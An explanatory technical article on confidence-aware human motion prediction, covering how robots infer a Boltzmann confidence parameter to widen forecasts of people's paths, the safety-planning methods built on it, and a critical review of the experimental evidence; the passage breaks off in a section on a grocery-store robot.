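# Confidence-aware human prediction: how a robot can notice that its model of a person is failing

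## How a robot predicts where a person will walk, and how the prediction fails

Confidence-aware human prediction is a technique for robots that move among people. The robot forecasts where a nearby person will go, keeps estimating how well its forecasts match what the person is doing, and leaves more room when the match is poor. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the technique in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018).

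Fisac and colleagues use the running example of a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that has to cross a room where a person is walking. The flying space is 3.66 metres square and 2 metres high. The person walks at about 1 metre per second, while the drone plans with at most 0.25 metres per second in each direction, so it cannot dodge at the last moment and must predict where the person will go. They assume that the person will not react to the drone, so the drone alone must avoid a collision. The drone's model includes the person's destination but not a coffee spill on the floor along the way. When the person swerves around the spill, a drone that relies on its forecast of a straight walk comes dangerously close.

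### Prediction from an assumed goal

Fisac and colleagues start from what the person wants and work out what someone who wanted it would do, whereas some other prediction methods learn directly from recorded movements which movement tends to come next. Their human model is the robot's set of assumptions about how a person's goals lead to actions. The state x is the person's position on the floor, and the action u is the next step, with a direction and a length. The reward is a numerical score for each action in each state, and θ stands for its parameters, which may be the weights on several things the person cares about. In the walking case, θ is just the destination g, and the reward is minus the distance walked, provided the walk ends at g.

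A step that looks cheap now can make the rest of the walk longer, so the model rates steps by their Q-value: the total reward a person can expect after taking a given action in a given state. For walking it is

Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

where the double bars denote length. The first term is the length of the step and the second is the straight-line distance that remains after it. A step directly towards the destination wastes nothing. Any sideways or backward step lengthens the whole walk and lowers the Q-value. (A pause costs nothing under this formula either, because a person who stands still has walked no extra distance.)

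People do not take the best step every time, so the model turns Q-values into probabilities:

P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; θ))

The sum runs over every action u′ available to the person and makes the probabilities add up to one. In this model, called the Boltzmann model, better actions are exponentially more likely, but any action is possible. The number β sets how closely actions follow the modelled reward. At β = 0, the Q-values have no effect and every action is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best action.

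A small calculation shows how much the prediction depends on β. Suppose a person is 3 metres from the destination and will take a one-metre step in one of eight evenly spaced directions. In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues used β = 0.05 and β = 10 as the low and high settings for comparison. The formula gives these probabilities for some of the directions.

| Direction of the step | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
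|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the destination | 13.2% | 29.1% | 96.4% |
| 45° to the left (same to the right) | 12.9% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| 90° to the left (same to the right) | 12.4% | 9.1% | about 1 in 116,000 |
| Straight back | 11.9% | 3.9% | about 2 in a billion |

To predict further ahead, the robot applies the formula again from each place the person might have reached, which gives a probability distribution over positions at each future moment. With β = 10, the likely positions form a narrow track to the destination. The forecast assigns a probability of less than 1 in 50 to a 45° veer off that track, which a person might make to avoid a puddle of coffee.

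### Where the formula comes from

The idea predates its use on drones. In the workshop talk *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Bajcsy (2019) lists the earlier work behind it, beginning with Luce's in 1959. The two most relevant works here come from cognitive science and machine learning, respectively.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) open *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* with the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. They proposed that observers infer a person's goal by using a rough model of how goals produce actions and working back from the actions to the goal. That model is the Boltzmann formula, in which β controls how likely a person is to leave the rational path "for unexplained reasons". In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated figures move among three marked goals and rated which goal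 each figure was after. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several versions of the model. The version with one fixed goal, in which β had to account for every detour, reached a correlation of 0.83 at best. A version in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.98, so the observers were making sense of much of the movement that the fixed-goal version had to treat as noise.

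The other line of work comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward from observed behaviour. Many rewards and many patterns of behaviour fit the same observations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages, which adds no further assumptions. The probability of a route again grows exponentially with its reward. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, used the same principle to predict where people will walk, so that a robot could plan paths that disturb them less.

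Fisac and colleagues cite the entropy argument but apply the exponential to single actions rather than to whole routes. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, a distribution over whole routes gives each route a third, while a model of single actions gives half to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others. In practice the gap can be small. On taxi trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the whole-route model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action model. The exponential is also not the only reasonable description of imperfect choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which random disturbances shift the value of each option and the person then picks the option with the highest resulting value.

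### What the model leaves out

All these versions need a list of the goals a person might be pursuing, and the list can be incomplete. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes the person correctly. More observation can help the robot find the right setting only if one exists.

In the coffee spill case, the drone's model has the right destination, but its reward counts only distance and so gives the person no reason to avoid the wet floor. Fisac and colleagues also set up a case in which the model lacks a destination. A person walks a triangle, going to one known location, then to a second, then back to the starting point, which is not among the model's destinations. The model fits the first two legs but not the third. Missing destinations must be usual outside the laboratory, since a person may be hunting for a mislaid object or pacing during a phone call, and no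 designer will list every such purpose in advance.

A robot that allows for uncertainty about a person's destination can still miss that none of the destinations it knows explains the person's movement. It can hold a belief, a probability distribution over the known destinations, and update it by Bayes' rule after each step. To do this, it multiplies the probability of each destination by the probability that the step had under that destination, then rescales so that the total is one. The rescaling preserves how well the destinations explain the step relative to each other, but discards how well any of them explains it. Suppose the belief is even between two destinations, and the person takes a step that had probability 0.02 under the first and 0.001 under the second. The probability of the first destination rises to about 95%, the same as if the step had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.04.

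*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can fail. Its model draws the person's heading from a bell curve centred on the direction of each destination, but the update is the same. A person walks straight towards a point midway between two destinations in the robot's model. Each step fits both destinations equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Each step is also only moderately probable under the model, so a long run of them is very improbable. The forecast therefore gives too little probability to the ground directly in front of the person, where the person then walks, and the robot and the person collide.

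### What a robot could do about it

Fisac and colleagues say that refitting the model as the person moves can help, but that limited sensing and scarce data restrict how far a robot can do this without overfitting, that is, mistaking accidents of the last few steps for a pattern. The robot may also have to commit to a plan before it has identified what the person is doing. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021), Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left while an oncoming driver might go straight or also turn. The car guarded against both manoeuvres for a while and then committed to one. With a rule-of-thumb commitment time of about a third of a second and a starting belief that favoured the wrong manoeuvre, the average closest distance between the cars was −1.55 metres, which means that they overlapped. When Bajcsy and colleagues computed the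 longest time the car might need to identify the manoeuvre, and delayed the commitment until then, the average was 0.54 metres of clearance. The car's model included both of the driver's options, but refitting θ cannot account for something that no value of θ represents, such as a coffee spill.

At the other extreme, the robot can guard against every motion the person could physically make instead of forecasting. This is safe as long as the person doesn't exceed the assumed top speed. But a person who can walk 1 metre per second in any direction can be anywhere within 2 metres two seconds later. If that person is standing in the middle of the drone's room, the circle covers everything but the corners, and in the same two seconds the drone can move half a metre along each axis. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the result the freezing robot problem. Past a certain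 level of complexity, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still lists worst-case planning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

As a compromise, Bansal and colleagues used the model only to discard very unlikely actions and treated the rest as equally possible. In their example, the forecast still includes the ground straight ahead, so the robot avoids it. The method works if the model correctly separates likely actions from unlikely ones, even if its exact probabilities are wrong.

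A designer could also keep the Boltzmann model and choose β cautiously, but any fixed value will be wrong part of the time, because the model can fit the same person well on one leg of a walk and badly on the next. A high β is efficient while the person heads for a known destination, but dangerous when they don't. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a parallel result for robots that learn what people want. A higher assumed β makes the robot more confident in its conclusions, including those it has drawn from people's mistakes. A low β makes the drone yield even to someone walking in a predictable line, and it can also be unsafe because it can underestimate how far a person will go. At β near zero, the model describes a person who picks a random direction at every step. After four one-metre steps, that person would typically be about 2 metres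 from the start, while someone walking to an unlisted destination would be 4 metres away.

### β as confidence in the model

A low β can be the right setting even when a person is behaving sensibly. β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient, and a high value is usually taken to describe a rational person and a low value an erratic one. In the coffee spill example, walking around the puddle is sensible, and the swerve looks irrational only because the robot's model of the person's reward leaves the puddle out. A low β would be right for that moment because of this gap in the model. Herbert, a co-author of the 2018 paper, gives the example on a project page of a bee flying into the room, which makes the person's next movements hard to predict without making the person any less reasonable.

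Fisac and colleagues therefore kept the formula but reinterpreted β as "model confidence", an indicator of how well the robot's model can explain the person's current motion. With this single number, the robot can register that its model is failing without knowing why. A spill, a bee and an unlisted destination all lead to steps that the modelled reward explains badly, and the robot responds by lowering β, which widens the forecast. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), states the general principle that current accuracy should determine how much confidence the robot places in the model's future predictions.

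*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Boltzmann formula for shoppers in a grocery store and still offers the older reading of β, as the shopper's rationality, alongside confidence in the model. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the interpretation affects how a designer should treat β. A designer might measure a trait of the shopper once and store it. But confidence in the model can be high while the shopper heads for a known shelf and low a second later, when the shopper stops to check a phone, so the robot has to keep inferring it from the shopper's steps.

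## Inferring model confidence from each observed step

While a person walks, the robot repeatedly works out what step the person has just taken, updates its belief about β, gives older evidence less weight, and makes a new forecast.

### From a movement to a belief about β

Sensors measure positions, but the Boltzmann model assigns probabilities to actions. The robot therefore inverts its motion model to find the action that would have moved the person from the last position to the new one. For a walker, it subtracts the last position from the new one. Fisac and colleagues measured positions about 235 times a second with infrared motion-capture cameras, and they note that a more realistic setting would need other sensing, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. With less accurate sensing, jitter in the measured position could look like a sidestep and lower the robot's confidence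 in a model that is working well.

The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β, θ) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, θ) b(β′)

Here b(β) is the probability the robot assigned to β before the step, P(u | x; β, θ) is the Boltzmann probability of the step given that β, and the sum runs over every value β′ the robot considers. β can be any number from zero upwards, but updating a belief over all of them would take too long, so Fisac and colleagues use about ten values on a logarithmic scale. If such a scale ran from 0.05 to 10, each value would be about 1.8 times the one before. Equal ratios suit the problem because raising β from 10 to 11 hardly changes a forecast, while raising it from 0.05 to 1 can more than double the probability of a direct step.

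A belief over destinations alone cannot show that every destination fits badly, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes that information. Adding a belief over β captures the poor fit by comparing the modelled reward with a baseline near β = 0, where the model spreads its probability almost evenly over all actions. A step that is less probable under the modelled reward than under this even spread is evidence against high values of β.

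In a constructed example, a person's destination is 10 metres ahead, and the person can step one metre forward, left, right or back. The robot considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10 and starts with equal belief in each. The person steps forward, then sideways.

| | Belief in β = 10 | Predicted chance that the next step is forward |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| After the forward step | 0.79 | 0.85 |
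| After the sideways step | 0.0004 | 0.26 |

The sideways step is much stronger evidence about β than the forward step. The forward step is only 3.8 times as probable under β = 10 as under β = 0.05, because even a person who moves almost at random steps forward about a quarter of the time. The sideways step is about 9,600 times as probable under β = 0.05 as under β = 10. The robot therefore gains confidence in its model slowly but can lose it after one unexpected step, which is safer near people than the reverse. If the person now resumed walking forward, it would take six steps for the robot's belief in β = 10 to rise back above one half.

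With only two values of β to choose from, the robot has to shift its belief from one extreme to the other. Adding intermediate values makes the change less abrupt. For example, β = 1 would give this pair of steps a probability of about 10%, against 7% for β = 0.05 and 0.003% for β = 10, so much of the belief would move to β = 1.

### Letting old evidence fade

Plain Bayesian updating suits a quantity that never changes, but the fit between a person and a model can change within a second. Suppose the person in the example had walked eight steps straight towards the destination before reaching the point 10 metres away. The odds in favour of β = 10 would have grown to about 44,000 to 1. After one sideways step, the belief in β = 10 would still be about 0.83, so the robot would keep predicting a straight walk even though the person had just stepped sideways.

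Fisac and colleagues avoid this by using a hidden Markov model, which treats β as a hidden state that can change between observations. Between updates, the robot moves its belief a little towards the uniform distribution, which gradually reduces the weight of older steps. A simple version keeps 95% of the current belief and spreads the other 5% evenly over the values of β. In the example, the belief in β = 10 levels off at about 0.97 however long the person walks straight, and a sideways step cuts it to about 0.003. It then recovers in three forward steps instead of six.

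Smoothing also prevents the robot from ever becoming fully confident in its model. Even when someone has walked straight for a minute, about 3% of the belief stays on β = 0.05, so the forecast keeps some probability off the straight line. With a higher smoothing rate, the robot detects changes sooner but gives more room to people who are behaving predictably.

### From the belief to a forecast

To forecast, the robot applies the Boltzmann formula step by step from the person's current position, once for each value of β. It then weights each resulting distribution over positions by its belief in that β and adds the weighted distributions together.

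The robot preserves its uncertainty about its model by averaging the forecasts rather than β itself. After the forward step in the example, the average β is about 7.9. A forecast using only that value would give another forward step a probability of 99.95%, whereas averaging the two forecasts gives 85%, with the remaining 15% due to the robot's uncertainty about its model.

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) stores the forecast as a series of grids, one for each future moment, with cells 0.25 metres wide. In a simulation with ten pedestrians, predicting two seconds ahead took about 0.15 seconds per person, and predictions for different people could run at the same time on separate processors.

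### When the destination is uncertain too

So far, the robot has known the destination, θ. If it doesn't, it can hold a joint belief over β and θ. The update has the same form, but the robot now keeps one probability for each pair of values, so ten values of β and five destinations require fifty probabilities.

A second constructed example shows what the joint belief adds. A person stands 10 metres from a door straight ahead and 10 metres from a desk to the left, and the robot initially considers both destinations equally likely. The person then steps backwards. This is the worst possible step for reaching the door, but only a sideways step relative to the desk, which is less bad. A robot with β fixed at 10 would assign 99.99% probability to the desk. A robot with a joint belief over the destinations and the same two values of β would assign only 0.006% to β = 10 and split the destinations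 almost evenly, with 51% on the desk and 49% on the door. This result is sensible because neither destination explains the step, so the step is weak evidence of which one the person wants.

Lu and colleagues still use this scheme in 2026. They maintain a joint belief over β and the person's goal, and use hardware acceleration to speed up the Bayesian calculation.

The joint belief is practical when θ has few possible values, but it becomes unmanageable when θ stands for, say, the weights of a neural network. To reduce computation in such cases, Fisac and colleagues propose that the robot estimate θ by some other method, such as picking the value that best fits the data, and update only its belief about β, as if the current estimate of θ were correct. They handled walking speed this way, with the drone keeping a running average of the person's recent speed and using it both to update its belief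 about β and to forecast the person's motion.

In the version that needs less computation, an error in the estimate of θ shows up as a low β, since the robot has no other way to account for steps that fit the estimate poorly. Fisac and colleagues suggest that the robot can use a fall in confidence to decide when re-estimating θ is worth the computation. If the robot fits θ to the same few steps that it then uses to judge the fit, however, the model will look better than it is.

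### What a low β predicts

When β is near zero, the forecast is wide but not necessarily cautious, because it describes a random walk, in which each step is almost independent of the one before. A person with a destination that the robot doesn't know usually walks steadily towards it. The model can't represent this because its prediction of the next step depends on the person's position but not on the direction they have been walking.

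When β = 0, each of the four possible steps has probability 1/4, so the probability that a person walks straight in a given direction for four steps is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. No other sequence of four steps leads to the point four metres away in that direction, so the forecast probability that the person will be there is also 0.4%, compared with 14% for the starting point. Because 0.4% is below the 1% collision risk that Fisac and colleagues allow their planner, a robot with no confidence in its model could plan to cross where the person is heading.

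Smaller steps make this worse. A person who walks two metres, picking each step's direction at random, will typically end up about 1.4 metres from the start after two steps of one metre each, but only about 0.7 metres away after eight steps of 0.25 metres.

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence of how steadily people walk. The researchers predicted pedestrians' paths by repeating each person's last observed movement. Their video recordings covered 1,950 people in five scenes, in places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each scene had a different layout of walkways and contained obstacles that people had to walk around. Over the next 4.8 seconds, the predicted positions were off by 0.39 metres on average and by 0.83 metres at the end. The best neural network that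 also made a single prediction was off by 0.44 metres on average.

Later work qualifies this result. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that learned predictors gave smoother and safer robot motion than a simpler baseline, though many navigation systems still assume constant velocity. In *AToM* (2025), a constant-velocity model performed about as well as the neural predictor Trajectron++, and both failed when a person left a straight path to give way to the robot.

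Frequent replanning reduces the problem with low β. Each new forecast starts from the person's latest position, and even a random walk gives each direction a probability of about a quarter one step ahead. The robots of Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1 metre per second moves 5 to 30 centimetres. But a new plan helps only if the robot can still get out of the way. The drone in the running example needs four seconds to move one metre along an axis, so it depends on the later part of the forecast, where the random walk is most misleading.

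### Discarding unlikely actions instead

Bansal and colleagues' method avoids the random walk because it doesn't multiply the probabilities of successive steps. At each moment, the robot calculates the probability of every action under its current belief and discards any action whose probability is below a threshold δ. It then computes every position the person could reach through any sequence of the remaining actions. Four steps straight ahead count as fully possible if each step passes the threshold.

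The calculation also tracks how the robot's belief would change along the way. If the imagined person keeps turning towards one destination, the belief shifts towards that destination, which changes the actions that pass the threshold next. Bansal and colleagues do this by treating the person's position and the robot's belief as one combined state and computing which combined states are reachable.

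At δ = 0 the method discards no actions, so the forecast covers everywhere the person could physically go. Raising δ shrinks the forecast, but setting it too high makes the forecast overly optimistic. If every action that is likely enough under the person's true goal also passes the threshold under the robot's belief, the forecast is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach through those actions. However, the forecast no longer shows which positions are more probable, so the robot has to avoid them all.

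When Bansal and colleagues tested the method on the person who walks midway between two modelled destinations, the ground straight ahead stayed in the forecast even at a fairly high threshold of 0.2. They also demonstrated the scenario with a wheeled TurtleBot robot and a human participant. The robot avoided the collision that an ordinary Bayesian forecast led to, but that Bayesian predictor had a fixed spread of 45° around the direction of each destination, which it could not widen. A predictor that inferred β would probably have lowered its confidence estimate during such a walk and put more probability on the middle. Bansal and colleagues did not test one, so their result does not show that the method is better than inferring β.

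The same reachability calculation can show how quickly a robot's confidence can change. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, the robot infers whether a person walks almost straight or picks headings at random. It starts with 90% belief in random movement, but the person actually walks almost straight. The robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 90% belief in the correct description. It takes 3.2 seconds if the person walks exactly straight, and 11.2 seconds if they keep veering by 15°, which is barely compatible with the almost-straight description.

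Bajcsy and colleagues, in their 2021 analysis of models that adapt online, asked how soon a robot could discover that its model is failing. Their robot considered two confidence levels, β = 0 and β = 1, and watched a simulated person in a bookstore, whom it expected to walk to the door. When the robot started with equal belief in both levels, the minimum time to reach 90% belief in β = 0 ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. With an observation about every 0.45 seconds, that is two to six observations. The robot needed longer if it began with more confidence in its model, or if the person was in a cramped corner, where shelves may leave no step available except one towards the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should replan faster than this minimum time and stay more cautious around people in confined spaces.

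These times are specific to their set-ups, partly because the meaning of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. But they do show that the first constructed example, in which confidence collapses after one sideways step, is a favourable case, with long steps and two widely separated values of β.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines the two methods for a robot car that meets a human driver. Its model assumes that the driver either leads, expecting the robot to adapt, or follows and adapts to the robot. The robot infers the driver's role together with β, discards improbable trajectories, and guards against any acceleration or steering within the range that the remaining trajectories cover. When β is low, this range widens towards everything the driver's car can physically do. Because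 the model assigns probabilities to whole two-second trajectories instead of separate steps, holding a steady course does not become improbable at low β.

In simulated roundabouts with a driver who fitted the robot's model, inferring β reduced the rate at which the safety system overrode the robot's planner from 23.3 under worst-case protection to 4.7. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the rate was 41.7, close to the 42.1 under worst-case protection. Neither method led to collisions with either driver. When Tian and colleagues removed the inference of β, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. They also tested inferring β with a model in which drivers never react to the robot. When the driver did react, the robot had little confidence in this model and never collided, but the override rate was 24.7, no improvement on worst-case protection.

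## Planning a safe path and testing it around people

Once the drone has a forecast, it has to find a path that keeps the risk of a collision low and allow for some error in following that path.

### Room for the robot's own errors

The planner treats the drone as a point that can change velocity instantly. This simplification keeps planning fast, but a real quadcopter has momentum, must tilt to speed up sideways, and drifts when the air moves. Designers often allow for these differences with a safety margin chosen by judgement, which may be too small. Fisac and colleagues instead calculated the margin with FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking), a method that Herbert, Chen and colleagues published in 2017.

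FaSTrack treats path-following as a pursuit game, as Bajcsy and colleagues explain in their 2018 work on several robots and several people. The physical robot, described by a more detailed model, chases the planned position. The game assumes that the planner moves in whatever way is hardest to follow, while wind pushes the robot in the worst direction, up to a set strength. Solving the game before the flight gives the tracking error bound, which is the region around the planned position that the robot never leaves, and a look-up table for the controller that keeps the robot there. For the quadcopter, the bound is a box because the model treats motion along each axis separately. In flight, the planner needs only the size of the box.

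The guarantee depends on the detailed model and the assumed limit on the wind. The calculation also becomes much slower as the model grows. *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy* (Fridovich-Keil, 2020) reports that a similar calculation for a vehicle model with only four variables took three days on a standard grid, compared with 30 minutes using a neural-network approximation. Because the box has to cover the worst wind, it is usually larger than necessary. In one of Fridovich-Keil's flight tests, the drone stayed well inside it.

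### Checking a path against the forecast

Fisac and colleagues count it as a collision if the drone enters a square 0.3 metres wide around the person at any height, even overhead. Enlarging this square by the size of the tracking box gives a rectangle on the floor around each planned position. If the person is anywhere in the rectangle, the drone could hit them. The planner adds up the forecast probability inside the rectangle and rejects the position if the total is above 1%.

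Suppose the tracking box is 20 centimetres wide. The rectangle is then a square half a metre across, which covers four 25-centimetre grid cells. If the forecast gives those cells probabilities of 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.2%, the total is 1.1% and the planner rejects the position, even though the person is unlikely to be in any one of the cells.

The planner searches a tree of positions, each paired with a time, so rejecting one position also removes every path that continues from it. It then looks for the remaining path with the lowest combination of distance and time. When the drone's confidence in its model of the person falls, the forecast spreads over more of the floor. The planner then rejects positions further from the person's expected route, and the drone leaves more room.

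This stops working if the forecast spreads too thinly. Suppose the robot knows nothing about where someone in a large hall is heading, and spreads its forecast evenly over everywhere the person could walk at 1 metre per second. Two seconds ahead, a square half a metre wide holds about 2% of the probability, so the planner rejects every position within the person's reach. Three seconds ahead, the same square holds 0.9%, so the planner accepts them all.

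Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added an analysis of this relationship to the journal version, and Fridovich-Keil's dissertation explains it in detail. If the threshold were zero, the planner would have to avoid everywhere the person could physically go, as in worst-case planning. At 1%, the forecast covers only part of that area, and a smaller part the further ahead the robot looks. Fridovich-Keil therefore suggests choosing the threshold to suit the replanning interval. A robot that replans less often has to rely on later parts of the forecast, so it needs a lower threshold for the same protection.

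### What the 1% limit covers

The planner applies its limit to one moment at a time, but the person's safety depends on the risk of the whole flight. That risk is

P(collision) = 1 − ∏ P(no collision at time t, given no earlier collision)

where ∏ multiplies the terms for all the moments on the path. The condition "given no earlier collision" makes the exact answer too slow to compute in flight, because the robot would have to consider whole walks rather than separate positions. With eight possible directions and ten steps, there are more than a billion walks.

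Dropping the condition would treat the moments as independent, which Fridovich-Keil calls excessively pessimistic. A person who is clear of the drone now will probably still be clear a tenth of a second later. If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten moments, assuming independence gives a total collision risk of 8.6%. Checking the same flight at a hundred moments would raise the figure to about 60%, although the flight would be no more dangerous.

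Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any single moment as their estimate for the whole path. The true risk can't be lower, since it includes the risk of a collision at that moment, but it can be much higher. A path with a risk of 0.9% at each of ten moments passes the 1% test, yet its total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. It is 0.9% if the same possible walks would cause a collision at all ten moments, for example if the drone hovers where the person might stand. It is 9% if no walk would cause a collision at more than one moment, as could happen when the drone flies across several routes that the person might take.

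Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate "will err on the side of optimism". They reply that the drone keeps replanning, so it can abandon a path when the estimated risk rises. This is reasonable for dangers that become visible early, but the drone is slow and may be unable to escape one that becomes visible late. The 1% limit also resets with each new plan, so it does not cap the total risk of a long flight.

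Fisac and colleagues' abstract calls the result a "quantitative, probabilistic safety certificate". Their proof covers only single moments. If the forecast is right and the drone stays within its tracking error bound, the probability of a collision at any one moment is no higher than the probability that the forecast places inside the rectangle. "Certificate" is too strong a word for a whole path, and the researchers later describe the result more cautiously. In the journal version, the paths are collision-free "to a good approximation", with a probability that the user chooses. Fridovich-Keil's dissertation calls the estimate a heuristic. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, writes that "we cannot provide a strong safety certificate", and adds that even a guarantee for one plan would not make later plans safe.

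### Experiments with recorded walkers

Because the method has no guarantee for the whole flight, the evidence for it comes largely from experiments. Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three set-ups, for a total of 48 walks. In the first, each person walked straight to a destination listed in the robot's model. In the second, they had to go around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the third, they walked the triangle whose final leg leads to an unlisted destination.

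The researchers then replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. They compared a drone that inferred β with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10. All three used the same planner and tracking error bound, so any difference came from how they handled β. For each flight, the researchers measured the smallest horizontal distance between the drone and the person and the time the drone took to reach its goal.

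| Set-up | Smallest distance with inferred β | Travel time with inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar to both fixed values | Similar to both fixed values |
| Unmodelled spill | Greater than with either fixed value | Shorter than with either fixed value |
| Unlisted destination | Similar to both fixed values | Several seconds shorter than with either |

The spill test gives the clearest support for inferring β, because the drone that did so both kept further away from people and arrived sooner. The drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that inferred β, and the reason is less obvious, since low confidence should make a drone cautious. One possible reason is that a forecast based on a random walk underestimates how far a person will go, though Fisac and colleagues did not test this. They had expected the low-confidence drone to be slower when the model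 was complete, but it was not. The test with the complete model therefore shows that inferring β does no harm there, but not that it helps.

Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β gave safer and more efficient paths with unmodelled obstacles or unmodelled goals. Their results for the unmodelled goal support only the gain in efficiency. The box plots summarise just 16 walks per set-up, so small differences may be due to chance. The two fixed values of β are also extremes. A designer choosing a single value would probably pick something in between, such as β = 1, and the experiments don't show whether inference would do better than that.

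A recorded person can't step aside, hesitate or speed up when the drone approaches. This matches the assumption that people don't react to the robot, which Fisac and colleagues defend for small drones that should disturb people as little as possible. They argue that if people do give way, the drone may benefit even though its plan didn't rely on this. But a test with recorded people can't show whether a real person would give way or would dodge in the same direction as the drone.

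The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadcopter, around a person who turned to avoid a spill. In Fridovich-Keil's account, a drone with β fixed at 20 kept predicting that the person would walk straight and came to the point of collision. With inferred β, the forecast widened as the person turned, and the drone corrected its course slightly. This shows that the whole system can run in real time, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

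### Several people and several robots

With more than one person in the room, the drone has to combine the risks from all of them. Bajcsy and colleagues computed a separate forecast for each person and treated the people as independent. If each of three people has a 0.4% chance of being in the drone's way at a given position, the combined risk is about 1.2%, and the planner rejects that position even though it would have accepted it if only one of them were there.

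People walk together and avoid each other, so their movements are not independent. Bajcsy and colleagues relied on inferred confidence to account for this. In their hardware trial, two volunteers had to walk around each other while two quadcopters crossed the room. The forecasts did not include this interaction, so they became less certain as the volunteers met, and one quadcopter waited for a volunteer to pass before continuing.

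The drones avoided each other by planning in a fixed order of priority. The first drone planned without regard to the others, and each later drone treated the paths of higher-priority drones, enlarged by their tracking error bounds, as moving obstacles. This requires reliable communication but avoids solving one very large joint problem. In a simulation of a 25-by-20-metre area of the Berkeley campus with ten pedestrians, all five robots reached their goals within 98 seconds. However, the simulated pedestrians moved away from robots, which made the task easier than the one Fisac and colleagues had set.

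### Braking for other drivers

The systems described so far use a hand-written reward, such as the distance to a destination. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies inferred confidence to Trajectron++, a neural network that uses the road layout and the recent movement of nearby vehicles to predict how drivers will steer and accelerate. Its output is a bell curve over the driver's possible actions. Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance of that curve by β. The prediction is unchanged at β = 1, and the curve becomes almost six times as wide at β = 0.03, the lowest value they use.

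The robot car then keeps a central range of the predicted actions and computes everywhere the other car could go using actions in that range. Repeating this calculation whenever β changed would be too slow, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a second neural network in advance to approximate the result for many ranges. They tested the system on two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic, with a robot car travelling at 21 metres per second. In one scene, a driver who had been stopped in the rightmost lane began a U-turn. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign. Trajectron++ had predicted that this driver would wait, partly because the surrounding cars stayed behind the line.

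| Scene | β | Distance to the stop line when the robot car detected the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-turn | Inferred | 47 m | Stopped before the intersection |
| U-turn | Not used | 5.3 m | Collision |
| Stop sign | Inferred | 37.3 m | Stopped before the intersection |
| Stop sign | Not used | 5.8 m | Collision |

These results show that inferred confidence can also catch a learned predictor's errors, with no need to retrain it. But Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes in which the predictor failed. They did not measure how often a wider forecast would make the car brake for a driver who posed no danger, which could matter a great deal on a busy road.

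Even at the lowest confidence, the system does not guard against everything the other driver could do. The range of actions it considers normally covers the central 7% of the bell curve, which Nakamura and Bansal chose to match the spread of forecasts sampled from Trajectron++. When β falls to 0.03, the range widens, but only to about 39% of the original curve. The other car can go quite far in three seconds by staying at the edge of that range, but a driver who brakes or swerves harder may leave the area the robot car is avoiding.

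### A robot in a room with five people

Earlier robots had to move slowly, partly because their forecasts took a long time to compute. Lu and colleagues removed much of this delay by simulating 8,192 copies of the person instead of calculating a probability for every position. For each copy, the robot samples a destination and a value of β from its current belief, then simulates random steps according to the Boltzmann model. The forecast for each part of the room is the share of copies that end up there.

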